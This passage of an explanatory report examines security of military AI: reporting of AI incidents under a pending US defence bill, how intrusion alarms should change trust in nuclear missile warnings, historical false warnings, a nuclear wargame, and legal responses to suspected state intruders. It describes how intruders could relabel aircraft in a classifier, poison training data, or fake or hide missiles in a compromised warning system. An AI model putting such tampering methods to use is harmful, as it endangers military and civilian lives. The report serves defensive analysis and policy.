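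That wording seems to require a halt, and it has no exception for a system in use during an attack. With the invented losses, an air force that obeyed it would accept a loss of 60 instead of at most 30 under degraded operation. The official could avoid this by classing the case as one for the programme alone, where restrictions are discretionary. But whoever chose the category would then be deciding whether to halt the system, and that person might be far from the mission. Congress could fix this by allowing degraded operation under a named commander's written authority until the repair is complete.

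The bill's definitions also leave a gap for uncertain alarms. It defines an incident as an event in which the AI system causes or could have caused harm, breaks its approved limits or performs materially worse, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit. An unfamiliar login to the classifier's server that has no visible effect on the classifier's labels does not clearly fit either definition. Staff might wait for proof before reporting it, even though a similar login elsewhere would make both alarms more informative.

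The bill also deals with authority. One section would require the defence secretary to review responsibilities for the security of the department's networks, which at least five offices now share, and then name a single official accountable for that security. Another would extend the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions about force, and would set "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for overriding it. NSPM-11 separately ordered that Directive 3000.09 be revised within 90 days.

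The bill is not yet law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version, which includes the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, a week after the Senate failed to begin debate on its own. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

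Allied guidance is voluntary, and it also doesn't specify what a commander should do when there is, say, a 15% probability of an intrusion. In 2023, cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries, led by those of Britain and the United States, endorsed guidelines on secure AI development. The guidelines advise organisations to treat incidents as inevitable, plan for different scenarios, keep offline backups and train responders to deal with AI. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI, like the Pentagon's, call for the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

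### Reporting and later review

Other users of a compromised component can protect themselves only if someone tells them about it. CISA's January 2025 playbook explains how companies, federal agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protection the information receives, and what CISA does with it (CISA, 2025). Defence contractors' contracts separately require them to report cyber incidents that affect protected military information within 72 hours, but this requirement does not cover every fault or odd output in an AI model. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

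Reporting is risky when the defenders are secretly watching an intruder, because each extra reader could reveal the investigation. A short report sent over a separate network, giving only the component and version, would let other users check their own copies without learning how the defenders found the problem.

People also report less if they expect punishment. The House bill would protect members of the armed forces, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith from retaliation based on that report alone. Even an officer who follows the rule perfectly and halts the classifier at 59% will raise a false alarm about four times in ten. If the force punishes officers for these false alarms, they will learn to wait for certainty before halting the classifier.

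Reviewers should therefore judge a decision by what the commander could have known at the time, which they can do only if someone recorded the probabilities, the losses and the reasons. They can then test the estimates against what happened. Of the alarms that staff gave about a 15% probability of being real, roughly 15% should have been real. Telling 15% from 30% with reasonable confidence would take around 50 such alarms. Most units will see fewer than that, so forces will have to pool their records and add the results of exercises.

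The estimated losses need the same scrutiny. If a halt with an estimated loss of 20 took three days to reverse instead of one, the next version of the playbook should raise that estimate, which would raise the evidence needed for the next halt. If the older equipment worked better than expected, the estimate should be lowered.

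## Intrusion alarms in nuclear warning and command

A leader who believes a false warning of a nuclear attack may start a nuclear war, and one who dismisses a true warning may lose the chance to respond. Comparing expected losses helps little when both losses are so large, but analysts can still work out how far an intrusion alarm should change a leader's belief that an attack is under way.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to nuclear forces. The American network contains more than 200 systems, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). There is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder altering a nuclear threat warning, so the evidence comes from American procedures, old technical failures and a wargame.

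### Two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick the missile up later, once it has risen above their horizon, and measure its path. The two kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack, an error an infrared satellite would not have made.

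American officials call confirmation by physically different sensors "dual phenomenology". According to Saltini and colleagues, the United States raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

The fullest public account of how operators assess a possible missile launch comes from a 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) examined a partly censored copy in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, and newer rules may have replaced the instruction. Operators first distinguish a possible launch from background noise, such as solar glare or the northern lights. They then judge whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, and notify the command centres. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, assesses attacks on North America. According to the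 instruction, operators can reduce anomalous reports but never eliminate them.

Missiles fired at American forces abroad may arrive within minutes, so regional warning units report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. By contrast, the instruction requires warnings of an attack on the United States itself to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks it is often misleading to assume that such clear information will be available. Both kinds of warning rely on the same infrared satellites and main ground station, so tampering with either could affect both.

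A second check on a launch warning protects against tampering only if the two sets of data stay separate. If both pass through one computer on their way to the commander, an intruder in that computer could fake both the launch and its confirmation.

### Outages and backup modes

The US military instruction already contains rules that resemble degraded operation and halting. A regional warning unit whose capability changes for more than two minutes, or seems likely to, must immediately report the outage, its cause and the expected time of repair. If the unit knows that a technical problem is producing false reports, it must stop them, if necessary by disabling the equipment that distributes its reports until the problem is corrected.

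Two ground sites normally work in parallel to process and distribute warnings of an attack on the United States. If both lose that ability, operators switch to a contingency mode with preset rules for releasing reports and deadlines for reporting by voice. Crews at the sensors can also read out their data in a fixed format if the data lines or the central computers fail. Voice reporting is slow, but it would be a useful fallback after an intrusion because it bypasses the central computers.

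Another rule guards against accidental reports by requiring an operator in a regional unit to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a report in peacetime. The site's commander may drop the second action in a crisis. Neither version would stop a false warning created by an intruder, because an operator who believes the screen will take whatever actions are required.

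These rules suit outages better than intrusions. Operators rate each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers, with green for at least 75% and red for less than 25%. A satellite system with tampered data could still cover the whole area and would presumably stay green. STRATCOM could add an integrity rating to show commanders when a warning came from equipment under an unresolved intrusion alarm.

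### The minutes available

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Launch under attack means firing nuclear weapons after a threat warning but before the enemy's warheads land. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) dates the American policy to 1979, when planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy land-based missiles and command centres. Being able to launch before the warheads landed was supposed to deter such an attack.

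Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence. That left at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, informing the president and the decision itself. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, the operator who first sees a warning has less than two minutes to evaluate and report it.

Launch under attack is an option, so a president may decide to wait. Falcone and colleagues, who want to replace the policy, argue that merely having the option pressures the president to decide quickly. They also cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike.

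Almost no investigation of an intrusion can be finished in 25 minutes. Technicians might have time to compare a file with its approved copy, but not to rebuild a platform or find out who broke in. The government therefore has to decide in advance how much weight to give a threat warning from a system it suspects has been compromised.

### What is known about AI in nuclear warning

Official statements show that American plans include AI, but not where it already operates. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, called AI "central" to modernising NC3, according to Saltini and colleagues. He wanted it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, and said that human judgment would remain the final authority on nuclear use. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has also said the Pentagon is integrating AI as it modernises NC3, according to Defense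 Daily's *STRATCOM*.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that existing warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Saltini and colleagues describe software that combines sensor data, characterises threats and presents options to commanders. Such software may follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, and none of the public sources cited here shows that a model trained on data now decides whether a flash of heat is a missile.

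Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way, though they acknowledge that they are inferring this from open sources. They cite, among other evidence, work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. These laboratories research weapons and nuclear security but don't run missile warning, so the partnerships are weak evidence about the use of AI in missile warning.

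Developers of a missile-warning model would have almost no real attacks to train it on, so they would need simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Operators could come to trust the model because it correctly reports "no attack" day after day, although days without an attack don't show how it would handle one. In the fictional scenario, the new software hides the raw sensor data, so the operator can't check its conclusion.

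### Reading the two alarms together

A leader may have to interpret a threat warning and an intrusion alarm at the same time. Suppose that, in a crisis, the odds of a nuclear attack in the next hour are 1 to 10,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the warning system is sound, a threat warning might be 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The warning then raises the odds of an attack from 1:10,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%. Even a warning from a sound system is probably false in this example, because attacks are so rare.

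If technicians know that someone has tampered with the system, the warning is much weaker evidence, since the intruder may have caused it. Suppose it now multiplies the odds by only 5. But the intrusion is also evidence of an attack, because an enemy about to strike has a reason to break into the victim's warning system beforehand. Suppose this multiplies the odds by 10. Then:

odds of attack = prior odds × factor for the intrusion × factor for the warning = (1/10,000) × 10 × 5 = 50/10,000

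Discovering the tampering reduces the probability of an attack from 9% to about 0.5%, which is still 50 times as high as it was before either alarm. A leader who ignored the warning and considered only the intrusion would estimate the probability at 0.1%.

The same method works when the system reports nothing. Suppose that a sound system would detect 95% of attacks, and that the compromised one would detect 50% of them and give a false warning in 10% of hours without an attack. The factor of 5 is the ratio of 50% to 10%.

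| | The system warns of an attack | The system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound system | about 9% | about 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |
| Compromised system | about 0.5% | about 0.06% (1 in 1,800) |

When an uncompromised system gives no warning, that is strong evidence that no attack is under way. When the compromised system gives no warning, an attack is more than 100 times as likely as when an uncompromised one gives none, and more than five times as likely as before anyone knew of the intrusion. If the intruder can hide every missile, the lack of a warning does not reduce the 0.1% probability of attack that follows from the intrusion alone. A government that discovers tampering should therefore discount the system's warnings and look for missiles by other means.

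The factor of 10 is the least certain number. States spy on each other's military networks all the time. If intrusions are just as common when no attack is coming, the factor is 1 and the probability after a warning is 0.05%. If technicians find code whose only use is to hide missiles, the factor might be 100 and the probability nearly 5%. The intruder's identity matters too. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to hide real missiles, so that its victim has less time to react. They think a terrorist group or a weaker state is more likely to fake an attack to start a war between others. Such a hoax would not be evidence that a real attack was coming.

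It will often be unclear whether the intrusion alarm is correct. Suppose it comes from a detector with the same error rates as the one in the air-defence example, and that the chance of tampering is 1% in an ordinary hour and 10% just before an attack. As in that example, the intrusion alarm alone makes it about 15% likely that the system is compromised. If a threat warning follows, the probability of compromise rises to about 95%, because a compromised system gives false warnings far more often than a sound one. The probability of an attack is then about 0.9%, much closer to the figure for a compromised system than to the 9% for a sound one. Even an unconfirmed intrusion alarm can therefore greatly reduce the probability of attack that a threat warning implies. The reduction would be smaller if the tampering rarely produced false warnings.

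A separate radar can resolve much of this uncertainty. If a reliable radar also detects missiles, and that detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000, the probability of an attack rises from 0.5% to about 83%. If the radar covers the missiles' path and would normally detect 95% of attacks, but detects nothing, the probability falls to about 0.025%. Both results assume that the radar's data bypass the compromised computer.

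### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because realistic test data had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though without the president. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

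On 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed a few incoming missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any sensible pattern, displays at different headquarters disagreed, and the sensors showed no missiles. The problem came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

The Soviet Union had its own false warning on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after it had shot down a South Korean airliner. New Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

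Operators dealt with many lesser alerts in these years. Hayes cites a 1985 thesis that found American conferences to evaluate possible threats were four times as frequent in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s. Only six of these led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference.

Faults or misreadings, not intruders, caused all three famous cases, and none of the cases involved modern AI. The 1979 case most resembles tampering because convincing false data reached the screens. Officers could identify the data as false because they had access to sensors outside the contaminated computer, and such access would also help against an intruder.

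Some of the other clues might be missing after an intrusion. A broken chip produced absurd numbers in 1980, but an intruder who knew how the system worked could make the counts plausible and show the same attack at every headquarters. An intruder could also invent 500 missiles instead of five. Officers who looked only for technical oddities might then find none.

### The 2023 wargame

Many scholars expect that a state which fears for its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will be tempted to strike first while it still can. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, warned that the superpowers could come to fear their vulnerability enough to seriously consider striking first. According to a related theory, a frightened state may instead try to ensure it can retaliate by putting its forces on alert, automating launches or giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority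 to launch. These steps reduce the pressure to strike first but make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested these ideas in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

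The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to break into the neighbour's NC3. Some had a vulnerability, meaning intelligence reported that the neighbour had an exploit against their own NC3. Others had both or neither. A cyber attack using an exploit would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

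| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | – |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | – |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did so, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on alert. Among players in those teams, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

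The greater danger came from overconfidence. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans. Teams often combined the exploit with conventional attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

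Vulnerability was still dangerous, though less directly, because many teams responded to it by predelegating or automating nuclear use. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues give examples of such plans but no percentages by condition, so it is hard to judge how much more often vulnerable teams made them.

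These results count against the theory that a known vulnerability quickly leads to a first strike and support the theory about predelegation and automation, but they are not conclusive. If the conditions had about the same number of teams, each had fewer than 30, so the 21% that used nuclear weapons would be about six teams. Only 16% of players called themselves nuclear experts, and no opponent reacted to their decisions. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber attack unrealistically powerful to test whether even an extreme threat would change behaviour.

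The game also differs from an intrusion alarm in a warning system. Teams learned of a vulnerability from an intelligence report rather than from a doubtful alarm they had to interpret. The vulnerability affected their ability to launch but not their information about the enemy. They had about three hours for both scenarios, far longer than a president would have after a threat warning. The game therefore doesn't show what leaders would do if an intrusion alarm and a threat warning arrived together.

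### Central hubs and trust in data

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger depends on how a network is built. In a network with a few large hubs and few connections between them, one successful attack can do enormous damage, which may tempt an attacker who expects to disable the other side before it can respond. A network with many small hubs and alternative routes is much harder to disable, but it is less efficient and more expensive. If it becomes too complicated, its own users may misunderstand it, which makes accidents more likely.

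Warning networks now have so many varied sensors that losing one usually matters little, unless it is the only one that can see a particular launch site. But their data increasingly go to a few processing centres, where AI can help to merge them and preserve the overall picture when some sensors fail. AI can also discard readings that conflict with the rest. However, an intruder in a processing centre could corrupt the merged picture without touching any sensor.

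Schneider considers attacks on trust in data both the most dangerous and the most likely. An intruder who makes small changes to the data may lead operators to distrust everything the system reports, especially if they don't understand how its algorithms work. She expects the risk of accidental nuclear use to be greatest when forces are already on alert and commanders have predelegated authority.

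Her article is theoretical and does not measure these risks, so her ranking of the dangers is only a judgment. She also notes that people have so far reacted very cautiously to false nuclear warnings. But her argument fits the arithmetic above, in which a leader who stops trusting the system can no longer rely on its warnings or be reassured when it gives none. An intruder could cause this loss of trust just by letting the defenders find the intrusion.

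### No launch on suspect data

A state could adopt a rule never to launch on a threat warning from a system with an unresolved intrusion alarm. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, argue that leaders cannot trust a compromised system when making decisions. Under this rule, the suspect system would no longer count as one of the two required sensors, but operators would still investigate its warnings.

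The deterrence objection is that an enemy could set off an intrusion alarm just before attacking and so take away the victim's option to launch under attack. An enemy who expected this to work might be more willing to strike first.

This objection is fairly weak for the United States. The rule would forbid only launching before the warheads land, and submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards. Many of the missiles in silos could too, if the MIT simulations are right. The objection is much stronger for a state with a few land-based missiles and no secure submarines, because waiting might cost it the whole arsenal. Such a state might reject the rule or turn to predelegation, which could be more dangerous than launching on warning under central control.

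### More time to decide

Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a policy proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led NORAD. After a threat warning, the president could order a delayed strike, which the forces would carry out even if the president had died or communications had failed. The president could cancel the strike if the warning proved false. The delay would give technicians time to check a suspect system and let other sensors confirm whether warheads had landed.

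Critics can object that delay exposes missiles and command centres to destruction and that an enemy may hope to exploit the confusion. Falcone and colleagues reply that a delayed order would strengthen deterrence because killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation.

They also acknowledge that an intruder might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the president to order the delayed strike, and then block the message that cancels it. They think the delay and alternative communications would make this difficult. Still, a strike that goes ahead unless cancelled is a poor choice when the communications may be compromised too. It would be safer to require positive evidence before the strike, such as nuclear explosions confirmed by separate sensors. American forces already have satellites that detect nuclear explosions, and the STRATCOM instruction requires an assessment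 of every explosion. An enemy could attack those sensors as well, but would then have to defeat another independent system.

### Separate backup sensors

Backup sensors would help most if they had their own communications and processing, and if operators could see the raw data. Schneider regards duplicate hubs for warning and command as the safest option and the most expensive. Defending the existing hubs better would be cheaper, but it is hard to prove that such defences will hold.

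A rival may object that better sensors are also useful for attack. Sensors that track missile launchers for warning can help target them, and a state that fears for its launchers may put them on higher alert. Radars that only watch for incoming missiles are less threatening than satellites that follow mobile launchers. Better communications and separate processing for existing sensors should cause even less concern.

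If all sensors have to agree, adding more can also worsen the "silent sensor" problem described earlier, because an enemy may need to blind only one of them. A state can reduce this problem by investigating a warning from any single sensor but requiring independent confirmation before a launch.

Backup sensors tend to strengthen deterrence. Schneider and colleagues conclude from their wargame that resilient networks could make attackers less confident in their exploits, and in the game, that confidence was associated with nuclear use. A backup also makes the other safeguards less risky, because a state that excludes one suspect system can still get confirmation from another.

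### Human control of nuclear use

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. General Cotton expressed the same policy in his statement about human judgment. Human control gives someone the chance to doubt a threat warning, as Petrov did.

Supporters of automated retaliation argue that human control makes deterrence less credible, because an enemy might hope to kill the leaders or frighten them out of responding. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders died. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system.

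An experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz offers some support for the claim about credibility. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* reports that they questioned over 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO if it intervened. When an automated system controlled the threatened strike, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Many participants did not change their view.

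The experiment tested a threat made to help an invasion succeed, so its results may not apply to retaliation after a nuclear attack. An automated threat is credible because nobody can stop the system from retaliating, but this also means nobody can stop it from responding to an attack that an intruder has faked. Submarines that can survive a first strike give a state a safer way to make retaliation credible.

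A promise of human control also leaves open who decides and what information that person has. Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, and predelegation also keeps a human in charge, but one who may have less information and experience than a president. Even a president has little control if the screen shows only a compromised system's conclusion. A useful promise would specify who may decide, forbid transferring that authority merely because of a cyber attack, and ensure that the person sees any unresolved intrusion alarm together with the threat warning.

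## Responding to the suspected intruder

A government should be reasonably sure which state was responsible for an intrusion before acting against it, because disabling the wrong country's servers would harm an innocent country, which may hit back. Attribution matters much less for defensive measures within the government's own systems. A technician restoring an altered model needs to know what changed but hardly needs to know who changed it, and if an air force switches off its own classifier by mistake, the harm falls mostly on its own country.

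Acting against another state also requires more things to be true than halting a classifier does. In the air-defence example, the probability of a compromise was 59% after a positive second check, which was enough to halt the classifier. Suppose analysts are 80% sure which group of hackers was responsible if there was a compromise, and 75% sure that a particular government directed the group if they have identified it correctly. The probability that this government is responsible is then 0.59 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 35%. Even if technicians prove the tampering, the probability rises only to 60%.

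### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution means deciding who carried out an intrusion and whether a state is responsible for it. Technical attribution connects the intrusion to computers, tools and people. Analysts compare malicious code with earlier samples, trace the servers the intruder used, and look for habits such as regular working hours. A skilled intruder can fake all of this evidence. The code that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained fragments resembling the work of North Korean hackers, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Poisoned training data can be even harder to trace, because the attacker may never have broken into a system.

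Circumstances can mislead analysts too. In February 1998, while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

Political attribution is a government's decision to treat a state as responsible for an intrusion, whether privately or publicly. Leaders may rely on intelligence they can't disclose, and they also consider how an accusation would affect their other dealings with that state. Political attribution can take months. The malicious SolarWinds updates came to light in December 2020, American agencies called the operation likely Russian in January 2021, and the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April.

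Legal attribution means determining whether an act counts as the state's own. The usual starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence services do, even if they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

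Control is hard to prove. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping a rebel force did not make a state responsible for everything the rebels did. The state had to have effective control of the particular operations. Under this test, a government that merely tolerates a gang of hackers would not be responsible for what they do, though it may breach a separate duty by letting them use its territory.

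### Silence, messages, accusations and sanctions

A state that suspects another of an intrusion can respond in several ways without needing a legal excuse. The mildest is to repair its system and say nothing to the suspected government. This requires no evidence of who was responsible, but if the suspicion is correct, the intruder faces no consequences and may try again. A very long silence could also weaken a later legal claim, because a state can lose the right to complain if its conduct shows that it has accepted the matter as closed.

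To send a private message, a government needs enough evidence to choose the recipient and to be taken seriously. It can ask whether the other side knows anything about the activity, which commits it to much less than an accusation would. But asking alerts the intruder that it has been detected or, if the government has chosen the wrong country, reveals to a possible rival that one of the government's systems is vulnerable. A message is still worth sending when the intruder may not realise how sensitive the system is, for example when an apparently ordinary military server also carries nuclear warnings.

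International law doesn't forbid public accusations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. This commitment isn't binding, and the United States and Britain deny any legal duty to publish their evidence. In practice, an accuser needs evidence that allies will believe. A mistaken public accusation is hard to withdraw because leaders have staked their reputations on it and voters may expect punishment. It also makes the state's next accusation less credible.

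Expulsions and many sanctions are acts of retorsion, which means they are unfriendly but lawful. A government may expel diplomats without giving a reason. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly in response to the SolarWinds operation, and Russia then expelled ten Americans. If a sanction conflicts with a treaty, such as a trade agreement, the state must rely on an exception in the treaty or justify the sanction as a countermeasure. A mistaken sanction punishes companies and people who did nothing, and the other government will probably retaliate.

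### Countermeasures and the risk of being wrong

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that international law permits against a state that acted unlawfully first. The victim might suspend a treaty obligation or disable the servers the other state is using for the intrusion. Under Article 22 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, such an act isn't wrongful if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54.

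A state may take countermeasures only if the intrusion was unlawful, and many intrusions may not be. The best-known guide to this question, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), sets out how experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia thought existing law applies to cyber operations. They concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used may do so. So if an intruder only copied a target list, the victim may have no right to take countermeasures.

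Tampering is different because the experts thought that changing data in a way that interferes with another state's key defence activities would violate its sovereignty. Relabelling aircraft in an air-defence classifier fits that description well. But governments disagree about the rule. Britain holds that sovereignty alone doesn't create a specific prohibition on cyber operations, so Britain would have to identify another rule that the tampering broke. The legal status of a backdoor that nobody has triggered is even less clear.

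A state may not use countermeasures as punishment. Article 49 of the text annexed to the UN General Assembly's 2001 resolution on state responsibility permits them only against the responsible state, and only to induce it to meet its obligations, which include stopping the act and making reparation. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow normal relations to resume, so wiping a server is harder to defend than blocking it.

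Under Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Article 51 requires it to be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the original act and the rights involved. The commission adds that a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the original act or a closely related one. A limited operation against the hackers' computers would therefore be easier to justify than cutting off a country's banks.

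Article 52 requires the victim to call on the other state to comply with its obligations, announce its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. An announcement could let the intruder move to other servers before the victim acts, but the article permits urgent countermeasures without the announcement or the offer. Britain says it need not give prior notice when responding to a covert cyber intrusion. Under Article 53, the measures must end once the other state has complied. Article 54 leaves open whether allies may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. Estonia has said they may, while France has rejected the idea.

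The commission says that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may be responsible for an unlawful act if the assessment is wrong. Acting in good faith does not remove that responsibility. If the victim was 90% sure who was behind the intrusion but disabled an innocent country's servers, it has broken the law and owes reparation, and the innocent country may be entitled to take countermeasures of its own.

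The expected-loss rule from the air-defence example also favours caution here. If a mistaken countermeasure does nine times as much harm as a justified one does good, taking countermeasures is worthwhile only when the victim is more than 90% sure of the whole chain, from the tampering to the government's responsibility. Neither the 35% in the example nor the 60% that followed proof of tampering would be enough.

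### Necessity

Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation in an emergency without showing that anybody wronged it. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state can't rely on this plea if it contributed to the emergency.

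The commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground off England in 1967, outside British waters, and leaked large amounts of oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It didn't have to prove that Liberia had done anything wrong, because the oil was dangerous whoever was to blame.

Suppose false aircraft tracks are reaching an air-defence centre from a server in a neutral country while real bombers approach. The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that a state may plead necessity even if it doesn't know who is behind an operation, so the defenders might lawfully disable that server. But the plea fails if they can block the feed or switch to a clean fallback, even if that is less convenient. A force that has prepared good alternatives will therefore seldom need to disable a foreign server or be able to justify doing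 so on grounds of necessity.

A state pleading necessity needs evidence of the danger, not of who caused it. The International Law Commission requires the peril to be objectively established, not merely feared as possible, though the state may rely on evidence reasonably available at the time. An intrusion alarm that is 15% likely to be real would hardly qualify. If the state is wrong, it has acted unlawfully against a country that may have had no part in the intrusion. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage.

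### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. Most states reserve that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can qualify. The *Tallinn Manual* experts judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. Tampering that made an air-defence system shoot down a full airliner could well amount to an armed attack. The experts disagreed about whether an operation that causes severe harm without physical damage or injury can qualify.

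Tampering that hides incoming bombers may matter mainly as the first step of an attack. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building, and press reports have claimed that Israel first blinded Syrian air defences electronically. Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent armed attack, but they disagree about how close the attack must be. A compromised radar display would be a very weak basis for a military strike if no independent source showed aircraft or missiles.

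A 2003 ruling by the International Court of Justice shows how much proof it expects from a state claiming self-defence. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim of self-defence. Those weapons left physical fragments and, in some cases, serial numbers, but an altered label in a database would leave neither.

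Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the UN Security Council immediately. A state that attacks the wrong country has started an unlawful armed conflict, and compensation cannot undo the deaths. A state should therefore use force in self-defence only in response to an attack that it can confirm outside the compromised system.

### Spying or preparing to attack

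Even a government that knows who broke in may not know why. An intruder who wants to copy a classifier's settings and one who wants to change them later both need administrator access. Suppose 5% of intrusions into an air-defence network are preparation for an attack and the rest are spying. If both kinds are equally likely to begin with a stolen password, finding one leaves the probability of preparation at 5%. If technicians then find code that relabels hostile aircraft, and such code is 100 times as likely in preparation for an attack as in spying, the probability rises to about 84%. Even then, the intruder may have placed the code in case of a war that no leader has decided to start.

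Ben Buchanan, a political scientist, showed in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) how this uncertainty could drive states towards conflict. He built on the older idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself frighten another. A state that wants to be able to disrupt an enemy's network in a war must often break in long beforehand, because gaining access takes time. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, entered computers used by Chinese military hackers and learned about their plans. The victim sees the intrusion but not the motive, so it has to allow for the worst explanation and may respond with intrusions of its own that frighten the first state.

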